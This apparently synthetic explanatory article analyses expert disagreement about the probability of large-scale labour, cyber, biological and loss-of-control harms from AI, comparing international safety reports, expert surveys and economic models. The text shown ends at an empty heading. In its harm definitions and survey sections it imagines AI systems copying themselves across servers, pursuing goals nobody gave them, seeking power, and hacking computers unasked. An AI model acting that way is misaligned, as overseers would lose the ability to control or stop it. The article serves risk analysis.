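# Expert disagreement about how likely large-scale labour, cyber, biological and loss-of-control harms from general-purpose AI are

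## What harms are in dispute, and what does it mean to call them likely?

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing scientific data. Researchers disagree about how likely it is to cause harm on the scale of a whole society, mainly through mass disruption of the labour market, large cyberattacks, biological attacks, and loss of human control over the AI systems themselves. One expert's estimate can be ten times another's, and sometimes more than a hundred times.

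The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) summarises the disagreement. Governments at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023 had agreed to support a scientific review of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it, and 75 experts contributed to the interim version of May 2024. In its summary, they grouped the four harms together as risks that "could emerge" as capabilities advance, and noted that researchers debate how likely they are. They wrote that views often differ because people have different expectations about what steps society will take to limit the harms, how well those steps will work, and how fast AI capabilities will advance.

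If that is right, two researchers can read the same experiments and still disagree widely because they expect different things of governments and companies. The explanation is hedged with "often", and it includes no estimate of how much of the gap each expectation accounts for. The contributors also chose not to discuss policy interventions or how regulation might change the speed of development, which excludes much of what society might do.

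### How the wording changed

The interim report contains very little recorded dissent. Members of its advisory panel, nominated by thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations, could ask the secretariat to print their differing views, but only those of Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland appear. He found the tone excessively negative and worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever steps people took. He also called the lack of attention to human-rights assessments a significant omission. Neither objection disputes how likely any harm is, although the first concerns how much human choices matter. In his note as chair, Bengio wrote that the field was far from a consensus on many important questions. He wanted the next edition to be more explicit about how compelling particular studies were.

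That edition came out in January 2025, with 96 contributors. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, kept the four harms but reported that experts disagreed in how they interpreted the existing evidence. Some thought such risks were decades away, while others thought general-purpose AI could lead to societal-scale harm within the next few years. The dispute was now about timing, and the key findings no longer included the explanation based on expectations about society. One person could agree with both statements, for example by giving a 5% chance of such a harm by 2030 while thinking the 2050s the most probable decade for it.

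The 2025 contributors were more specific about loss of control. Some experts considered it implausible within the next several years, and some considered it likely. Others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because the outcome could be severe.

Expectations about the pace of AI can also shift quickly. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract-reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to keep this in mind when reading the risk assessments.

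In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) examined the disagreement separately for each harm. For cyberattacks, the open question is whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. For biological weapons, it is how much novices are held back by the remaining obstacles, such as obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Economists disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different beliefs about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

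In their conclusion, they also write more generally that contributors differ on how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become, and whether current safeguards and risk management will prove adequate. The pace of improvement was also on the 2024 list, but severity is new. A single question about existing safeguards has replaced the two expectations about society, and it is narrower because it leaves out measures that nobody has taken yet. Bengio and colleagues reported much more agreement about the present: capabilities had improved faster than many experts anticipated, and techniques for managing the risks were getting better but remained insufficient.

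### The four harms and how they come about

Bengio and the interim contributors counted a model as general-purpose if it could perform, or developers could adapt it to perform, a wide variety of tasks, even within a single domain such as structural biology. A general-purpose model therefore need not be artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks. The contributors also distinguished a model, such as GPT-4, from a system that uses it, such as the ChatGPT app.

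The harm definitions below follow the 2026 edition. The large-scale examples are invented and only illustrate the kind of event forecasters have in mind.

- Labour market disruption is a significant change in the availability of jobs, the skills they require, the distribution of wages or the nature of work. Picture a country where firms hand most bookkeeping, translation and customer support to AI within five years, and where a tenth of the workforce is still looking for a job two years later.
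- A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to gain access to a computer system, network or device, for example to steal or destroy information. On a large scale, a criminal group might use AI to exploit a flaw in software that many hospitals and power companies share, so that several regions lose electricity and emergency care for weeks.
- A biological attack is the deliberate release of a pathogen or toxin to cause disease, death or incapacitation in people, animals or plants. The large-scale case would be an epidemic that kills hundreds of thousands of people, begun by a small group that could not have made the pathogen without help from AI.
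- Loss of control is a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. One might imagine a system that has copied itself to servers in many countries and pursues a goal nobody gave it, and that the authorities can stop only by switching off much of the world's cloud computing.

Bengio and colleagues note that some experts take seriously the possibility that loss of control could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Their section on loss of control is limited to active cases, in which AI systems undermine human control. In what they call passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control. A forecaster who also counts passive cases should arrive at a higher estimate.

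All three reports sort risks by how the harm comes about. Cyberattacks and biological attacks fall under malicious use, because a person intends the damage. Loss of control falls under malfunctions: a system does something that its developers and users did not want. Labour disruption is a "systemic" risk, one that results from widespread use across the economy, and it can happen even if every system works exactly as its makers intended. (The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

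A forecaster needs different facts for each of these routes. For malicious use, they need to know how many people want to cause such harm, what stops them today, and how much of that obstacle AI removes. For the labour market, they need to know about costs, how fast firms adopt the technology, and what new work may follow. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues list sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity to do so. Bengio gave nearly the same list at a meeting at UN headquarters in September 2026, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026).

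These categories can overlap. A person could instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control, and that would be both misuse and loss of control. An AI system that broke into other computers without being asked could count as both a cyber harm and loss of control. Anyone who adds up the probabilities of the four harms has to decide which category such cases belong in to avoid counting them twice.

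### What a probability has to specify

Many public warnings include no probability. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel of 40 experts, co-chaired by Bengio, published a preliminary report, with a fuller one to follow in 2027 (NDTV, *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*). Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase (The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*). People who put the chance of such harm anywhere from one in ten thousand to one in two could agree with that statement.

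The interim report's glossary defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so two people who both put the probability of a harm at 1% may still disagree about whether the risk is high. To compare their numbers, a reader has to know how each of them understood the question.

How likely a harm is depends partly on the threshold for counting it. An attack that kills at least a thousand people is more likely than one that kills at least a million, because the first category includes every attack in the second as well as smaller ones. Loose wording can change this threshold unnoticed. The interim contributors wrote of "large-scale labour market impacts", which could include falling wages or a scramble for new skills. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* described this as large-scale unemployment, which is narrower and therefore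 less likely.

The deadline can matter just as much. Suppose a harm has a constant 1% chance of happening each year. The probability that it happens at least once in *n* years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% over five years, 22% over twenty-five and 53% over seventy-five. People who agree on the annual risk can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of about ten because they use different deadlines.

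A harm can also involve AI without being caused by it. An attacker who used a chatbot to polish an email has carried out an attack "involving AI", but would probably have managed without it. A stricter question is whether the harm would have happened without AI. The 2026 glossary has a related term, marginal risk, for the extent to which releasing a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. The stricter question is usually more useful for policy but much harder to settle. Bengio and colleagues point out that a recorded rise in cyberattacks might reflect AI assistance or merely better detection.

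People leave their assumption about policy unsaid more often than any other. Suppose two forecasters, Ines and Tomas, are estimating the probability that biological attackers using AI will kill at least 100,000 people before 2036. They have read the same studies and agree about what AI can do now and will be able to do later. They also agree that the probability is 0.5% if governments make every supplier of synthetic DNA screen its customers and AI companies keep strong safeguards on their models, and 10% if neither happens. Ines assumes both will happen and answers 0.5%, while Tomas assumes neither will and answers 10%. Their answers differ by a factor of twenty only because they make different assumptions about policy, so laboratory experiments would not bring them closer.

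A more careful version of the question would make them weigh both futures:

P(attack) = P(safeguards) × P(attack if safeguards) + P(no safeguards) × P(attack if no safeguards)

If Ines thinks the safeguards are 95% likely, her answer becomes 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1%. If Tomas thinks they are 20% likely, his becomes 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 10%, or about 8%. The gap is smaller, and it now clearly comes from their disagreement about the safeguards. People can also give the same number for different reasons. A colleague who answers 1% because she thinks the biology is too difficult for novices, with or without safeguards, appears to agree with Ines, but the two would want quite different policies.

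The 0.5% and the 10% are conditional forecasts, since each assumes that something else happens. The 1% and the 8% are unconditional, which means that the forecaster has already averaged over the futures she thinks possible. Listeners easily mistake one kind for the other. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* quotes Bengio as telling the UN meeting in September 2026 that it is "almost certain" that there will be AIs smart enough to get through our defences. His claim was conditional on capabilities continuing to advance and on researchers failing to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He gave no probability for either condition. He was also predicting that such systems would exist, not that they would cause harm.

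### Whose numbers, and how to combine them

Surveys turn many answers into one figure, and the method used to combine them can affect that figure more than any single respondent does. Suppose seven people give a harm probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 20% and 60%. The median, the middle answer, is 1%. The mean, the sum divided by seven, is about 12%. If the most worried person goes from 60% to 95%, the mean rises to about 17% and the median stays the same. Both figures are correct summaries of the same group. Answers about rare and severe harms are often lopsided in this way, so a reader who sees only the median will miss the worried minority and may mistake that minority's view for the whole group's if shown only the mean.

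It also matters which experts are asked. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work and have some sense of where they are heading, but few have grown a virus or studied a labour market. A virologist or a security engineer can judge what stands between an attacker and a successful attack, but may have little idea what AI will be able to do in 2030. Economists know how firms and workers reacted to earlier technologies, but some doubt that AI will follow the same pattern. Each of the four harms depends on a series of events that spans several of these fields, and no profession has expertise in every step.

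The international reports draw on these groups together. The senior advisers to the 2025 and 2026 editions include the economist Daron Acemoglu as well as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The choice of contributors still affects the result. Bengio took no input from private-sector representatives for the interim report, to avoid conflicts of interest, though he acknowledged that companies had been the main driver of recent advances. All three editions also use the phrase "some experts", which could mean a handful of people or half the field.

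Several of the forecasting studies also include superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. They are practised at turning vague worries into numbers and at asking how often similar things have happened before, but they usually lack specialist knowledge of AI or biology. Their record also covers only questions that have already resolved, which tend to have short deadlines, while some of the forecasts in these studies cover decades.

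## What probabilities do the large expert surveys give?

In 2026, three research groups released surveys in which experts estimated the probability of harms from AI. Their estimates range from less than 0.1% to 70%. Much of that range is due to differences in the questions, since one group asked about an event that kills fifty people and another asked about human extinction.

### LEAP: a harmful event by 2050

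The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong track records (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) received responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry.

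In Wave 9 of its survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave 35% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Superforecasters are often less worried than experts. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, they gave much lower figures than AI specialists for the most extreme outcomes.

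The threshold for deaths is low enough that a single train crash could pass it if an AI system was at fault. Panellists most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They thought transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon were less likely sources. The 62% is therefore mostly a forecast about accidental failures and cyberattacks. Of the four large-scale harms, only cyberattacks are near the top of the panellists' list, and mass unemployment would hardly count as an event of this kind.

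The institute also asked about timing. If such an event does happen by 2050, both experts and superforecasters gave one chance in four that it would come by 2031, and an even chance that it would come by 2035. The experts' two answers together imply a probability by 2031 of

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

or about 16%, and the same sum for 2035 gives 31%. These are inferences. They multiply one median by another, and the median of each person's own product could be somewhat different.

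The panel gave a much lower probability to a larger harm, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 1% and 5% if it is rapid. An estimate that averages over both scenarios should lie between the two figures for each date. The highest figure, 5% by 2050, is a twelfth of the probability the panel gave the smaller event.

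### The MIT and Queensland study: 24 risks by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run for MIT and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see their peers' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk.

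The experts judged 24 risks, but each person rated severity only for risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated the severity of each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms or privacy. Severe harm stopped at $10 billion, so no level covered losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

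Most of the headline results assume "business as usual", in which organisations and governments continue what they already do and add no new measures against AI risks. On that assumption, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These included dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), power centralisation (18.0%), competition between AI developers or states (16.6%), and false information (12.8%).

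The "Weapons and cyberattacks" category covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. It combines malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons, so there is no separate figure for cyberattacks or biological attacks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the cause is human misuse, a system failure or an AI pursuing its own aims. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories, so adding the two percentages would count some disasters twice.

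For inequality and unemployment, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was 11% even if governments and companies take cost-effective measures against AI risks. Expected severity rose for every risk when the experts assumed no such measures, and the largest differences in catastrophic probability were 8 to 10 percentage points, so the figure under business as usual is probably between 11% and 20%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines this category to include worse jobs and exploitative relations between workers and employers, as well as job losses. The $100 billion threshold is roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so economic harm could pass it long before there was mass unemployment.

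The closest category to loss of control is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. Experts gave this an average probability of about 17% under business as usual. The category includes systems that seek power or copy themselves, even if people regain control.

### AI Impacts: extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. One of its questions asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, and the outcome includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power to decide what happens.

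In 2023 the median answer was 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to compare them with those of language models and found a mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

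The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People asked for a probability like this tend to pick round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answer. In the journal paper on the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, were already giving at least 10% to outcomes as bad as extinction. A small further rise in that share was enough to move the median to 10%. The mean, which does not jump in this way, rose by only about two percentage points.

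Critics of the survey have suspected that worried researchers were more willing to answer. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* (2025) that its invitations do not mention risk, and that about 95% of the people who began the 2023 survey finished it. The group also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was 5% as well. A core of committed worriers is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, although we don't know how the 85% who never replied would have answered.

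Portfolio also reports that AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The answers predate the capabilities AI systems gained in 2025 and 2026.

A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about other risks. In the same survey, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, and 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

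### Why the results seem to conflict

| Survey | What had to happen | By when | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9 | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | Median 62% |
| The same, calculated from two medians | The same | 2031 | About 16% |
| Saeri and colleagues, business as usual | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm, from weapons and cyberattacks | Late 2030 | Mean 21% |
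| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' 2024 survey | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The LEAP and Delphi figures look inconsistent. LEAP's 16% covers every kind of AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs at least $100 billion. The Delphi panel gave 21% to weapons and cyberattacks alone, although its death threshold for a catastrophe is one million. Any AI-driven disaster that kills a million people also meets LEAP's threshold, so someone who gave both answers would seem to be contradicting themselves.

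The surveys share a financial threshold, which makes them partly easier to compare. A cyberattack that froze payment systems for weeks might cost $100 billion without killing anyone, and would then count in both. But LEAP forecasters also have to include every accident that kills fifty people, so based only on the definitions of damage and death, their figures should still be higher.

It may matter more that LEAP asks about an event, while Saeri and colleagues describe catastrophic harm as an amount that need not come from a single disaster. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it when pilot testing showed that some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2025. Five years at that rate would come to more than $100 billion. Nobody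 knows how many panellists added up losses this way, or how much of the crime they blamed on AI, but those who did could give a high probability without expecting a spectacular attack.

Unlike LEAP's question, the Delphi study let experts count intangible harms, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". This could explain much of the 18.0% for power centralisation and some of the figure for dangerous capabilities, whose definition includes persuasion and political strategy. It probably explains less of the figure for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm, and that the thresholds may not match. They suggest that an authoritarian lock-in might be as bad as 100 million deaths, although the scale equates it with one million.

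**Means and medians.** LEAP reports medians, whereas Saeri and colleagues report means, which a worried minority can pull upwards. Their confidence intervals give a rough idea of how far this happened. For weapons and cyberattacks the 95% interval runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. It describes how much the average might shift if they had drawn a different sample of similar experts, and individual answers vary far more than that. The width of such an interval is roughly

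3.9 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of people)

At least 34 people rated this risk, so the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, is at least 18 percentage points. Since the average is 21% and no answer can be below zero, a spread that large means many experts probably answered well below 21% and a smaller number far above it.

The median is therefore likely to be lower. If the ratio of median to mean were the same as in AI Impacts' 2023 and 2024 results, the median would be between about 6% and 12%. This estimate is crude because the ratio comes from a different survey, but it shows that using the median instead of the mean could by itself bring the figure for this risk below LEAP's 16% for all AI-driven events.

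An expert with no firm opinion who spread the 100 points evenly across the five severity levels would put 20% on "catastrophic", close to the highest averages in the study. The panel as a whole did not spread its points evenly, because that would give an average severity of 3, and the five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49. But some individuals may have done so, and even a minority could raise the average. If a quarter of a panel divided the points evenly and everyone else put nothing on "catastrophic", the average would still be 5%.

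That may be why no risk fell below 5%, even with new measures. The 24 risks include exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups, and it is hard to imagine either killing a million people or costing $100 billion by 2030. The intangible harms may also explain those probabilities.

Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys also divide 100% among five outcomes, in their case long-run effects of advanced AI that range from extremely good to extremely bad. AI Impacts reports that the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2023, so having five outcomes does not push the typical researcher towards an even split of 20% each. A minority who divide their points evenly would hardly change the median, so the format is more likely to inflate means, which the Delphi study uses.

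Other features of a question can have larger effects. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median respondent put human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median answer was 1 in 15 million. People who work with probabilities every day may be less affected by wording, but it still changes AI researchers' answers. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, Portfolio reports, they gave an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098.

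The Delphi panellists were specialists in AI risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database and on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own field. One result suggests the opposite about specialists. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, but only twentieth when specialists rated its severity. Putting the Delphi questions to LEAP's economists and industry members would better test how much recruitment affects the answers.

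**The two surveys treated future policy differently.** LEAP's forecasters had to consider whatever governments and companies might do before 2050, while the Delphi experts had to leave out new measures in their business-as-usual scenario. The Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks was 12% with cost-effective measures, so someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely would say 16.5%. This is almost exactly LEAP's implied figure, but the match means little because LEAP's figure is for a different kind of event. The calculation does suggest that the policy assumption could account for several percentage points.

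These explanations are more than enough to resolve the contradiction. The published figures do not show how much each contributes, but the loose definition of catastrophe and the use of means seem the most important, since either could change the result by a factor of two. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a standard by which 21% would be consistent with 3%.

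AI Impacts' median is also hard to compare with LEAP's. AI Impacts' median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. LEAP's median expert gave the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A person could consistently hold both views, even though extinction is the worse outcome, because disempowerment need not kill anyone and AI Impacts sets no deadline.

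### Disagreement among people who answered the same question

Researchers disagree widely even when they answer the same question in the same survey, which differences between surveys cannot explain. In AI Impacts' 2023 data, Kauk found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Researchers were similarly divided in the 2024 survey, where about half gave less than 10% and a quarter gave at least 25%.

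Saeri and colleagues found that their experts mostly agreed that the typical level of harm would be around "substantial", but differed sharply on how likely catastrophe was. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record to base an estimate on, than about risks such as cybercrime. These differences remained after three rounds in which the experts read one another's reasons. The experts also disagreed about which risks were most worrying. When they named their three greatest concerns, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 27% of them chose.

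Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), found that roughly half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and roughly half from each expert's own uncertainty, averaged over questions on many subjects besides risk. If the same holds for questions about harm, two experts with quite different central estimates may each regard the other's figure as entirely possible, and a table of medians would make them look further apart than they are.

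Some of the remaining spread may come from respondents' unstated assumptions. AI Impacts' question does not mention what governments or companies will do, so each researcher has to make an assumption about that, as Ines and Tomas did in the earlier example. The Delphi study does specify a policy scenario, but only in a single sentence. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of new measures short, and concede that experts may have imagined different packages of policies. Under these conditions, a wide spread would be consistent with both the interim report's explanation and plain disagreement about the technology, and one number from each person is not enough to distinguish between them.

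## How likely is large-scale disruption of the labour market?

Predictions about AI and jobs range from almost no change in total employment to an economy where human work has little market value. Forecasters often have different time periods and kinds of AI in mind.

In one of the best-known warnings, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push overall unemployment to 10–20% within five years. He was especially worried about entry-level office jobs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites his warning alongside similar ones from other business leaders. American unemployment was about 4% at the start of 2025, so even the low end of Amodei's range would be about two and a half times as high.

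Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who advised the international reports, expects far less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated what AI would add to the American economy over ten years. Karger and colleagues summarise his estimate as about 0.07 percentage points of extra annual growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts it at roughly 0.05% a year, and the total gain in GDP at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. Despite these low estimates for output, Acemoglu sees a danger for workers. He thinks the most plausible outcome is that productivity rises while labour's share of income falls.

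In 2024, Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, modelled an economy in which machines can do almost all human work. In the model, productivity can grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. The result has no date because it depends on artificial general intelligence arriving. In earlier work, Korinek and Juelfs argued that an ideal planner would phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and have few reasons besides pay to value their jobs. On that view, a fall in employment could be a good outcome if people had another source of income.

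Acemoglu and Korinek could both be right, since Acemoglu describes a decade of limited automation and Korinek describes a world where automation is nearly complete. Amodei's warning conflicts more directly with Acemoglu's estimate, because both concern the next few years. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) think that economic estimates differ largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence and most economists do not. They also say that the low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models, such as GPT-4. The economist Tom Cunningham reached a similar conclusion in 2025, but Karger and colleagues tested it on economists' forecasts and found the opposite.

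### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Economists often analyse automation with a task-based model, in which a job is a set of tasks and a machine can take over some while a person keeps the rest. Several steps lie between a capable AI system and mass unemployment, and the process can stall at any of them.

A task is exposed to AI if AI can do it or help a person do it. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed. The estimate is a poor guide to job losses because it includes jobs that AI would make more productive. For example, a doctor who uses AI to read scans and a translator whom AI replaces both count as exposed.

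Automation also has to be profitable. A firm pays for the AI system, for connecting it to existing software, and for people to check its work, and is liable for its mistakes. If these costs exceed the wages saved, a person keeps doing the task. Acemoglu expects such costs to prevent much of the potential automation over the next decade.

Adoption takes further time even when it would pay. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, represents it with an S-shaped curve, in which the share of automatable tasks that firms have actually automated by time *t* is

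d(t) = D ÷ (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

Here D is the most that firms will ever automate, κ is the speed of adoption, and t₀ is when adoption is fastest. Workers and governments have time to adjust if κ is low. Amodei's deadline would require a κ high enough to compress the same total change into a few years.

Displacement then depends on demand. Suppose AI halves the time an accountancy firm needs to prepare a set of accounts, and the firm cuts its price. If customers order twice as many accounts, the firm needs as many staff as before. If they order only 10% more, it needs 55% as many staff. The effect on workers also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Bengio and colleagues report research showing that automating the expert parts of a job opens it to more people but lowers its pay, while automating the beginner's parts raises pay but reduces employment.

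Finally, displaced workers may find new kinds of work. After past waves of automation, workers went through hard periods of adjustment, but many later saw strong gains in real wages. Acemoglu's modest forecast doesn't rest on confidence that this will happen again. In an interview with MIT, he asked, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" and answered that nobody knows yet. Economists who model near-complete automation have the more basic objection that if AI can do almost any task more cheaply than a person, it can do most of the new ones too.

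Chen combines these steps in a model of labour's share of national income. New tasks raise the share and automation lowers it. Weak consumer demand can lower it further, because firms that lose sales may cut costs by automating more. Chen thinks this effect could be large, since the best-paid fifth of Americans account for 47% to 65% of consumer spending and many of them do the office work that AI is best at. Labour's share holds steady or rises if new tasks appear quickly enough. Otherwise it settles at a lower level, or keeps falling if AI improves fast enough and governments do nothing.

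That last possibility has weak mathematical support. In Chen's proof, the economy is stable if a certain quantity is negative, but faster displacement makes that quantity more negative, which is the reverse of what his text claims. He calls the model a stress test and gives no probability.

### Acemoglu's calculation, and what happens when an input changes

Acemoglu's estimate multiplies four numbers. He took 19.9% of tasks in the American economy, weighted by their value, to be exposed to AI. He judged that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. On those tasks he expected AI to save 27% of labour costs, and labour accounts for about 57% of the cost of doing them. The gain in productivity over the decade is therefore

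0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7%, which is the 0.07 percentage points a year that Karger and colleagues report. Acemoglu also thought that this was probably too high. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, the evidence on cost savings comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and firms will find it harder to use on complex work that depends on context. An adjustment of that kind brings the estimate down to about 0.05 points a year.

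If firms could profitably automate every exposed task and the other assumptions stayed the same, the gain would more than quadruple, to about 3.1% over ten years, or 0.3 points a year. That would still be far from an economic revolution.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) changes the saving instead. In experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8%. Projecting this forward gives an average productivity boost of 175.1% over the next decade, in place of Acemoglu's 27%. The calculation multiplies this by the same 19.9% and 57%, without a separate allowance for profitability:

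0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

A 20% gain is about 28 times Acemoglu's estimate. The larger boost accounts for a factor of about 6.5, and dropping the 23% figure accounts for a factor of more than four.

However, Acemoglu's formula uses the percentage saved on costs, which cannot exceed 100%, so the 175% rise in productivity has to be converted first. A worker whose productivity rises by 175% produces 2.75 times as much in an hour, so labour costs per unit fall by about 64%. With a 64% saving, the gain across the economy is 7%, or 1.7% if firms can profitably automate only 23% of the exposed tasks. Even a near-tripling of workers' productivity at a task has little effect on the whole economy if firms use AI for few tasks.

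For jobs, the first two numbers matter most. Multiplying them gives an estimate that firms will automate 4.6% of tasks in ten years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Chen does the same calculation with much higher inputs. At the middle of his range, AI can eventually do 60% of tasks and firms automate 80% of those, or 48% of all tasks. He sets no deadline for this. Neither figure is a forecast of job losses, since greater demand and new tasks can offset the effects of automation. But the two figures differ about tenfold even without any disagreement about how labour markets work.

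Critics also object to the ten-year limit. Acemoglu leaves out gains from better science because they may take more than ten years to arrive. An economist writing in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) replied that the result would be misleading if many of the gains came in years ten to fifteen. Whether AI will speed up science that much is disputed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2025 paper by the economist Benjamin Jones, who argues that any research steps that are hard to improve will become bottlenecks. It also describes a 2026 model in which growth can still explode if automation spreads through the other steps fast enough.

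Other estimates fall between these extremes. According to Karger and colleagues, the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects a 1.5% gain in GDP from AI by 2035, while the OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries.

### What has happened to jobs so far

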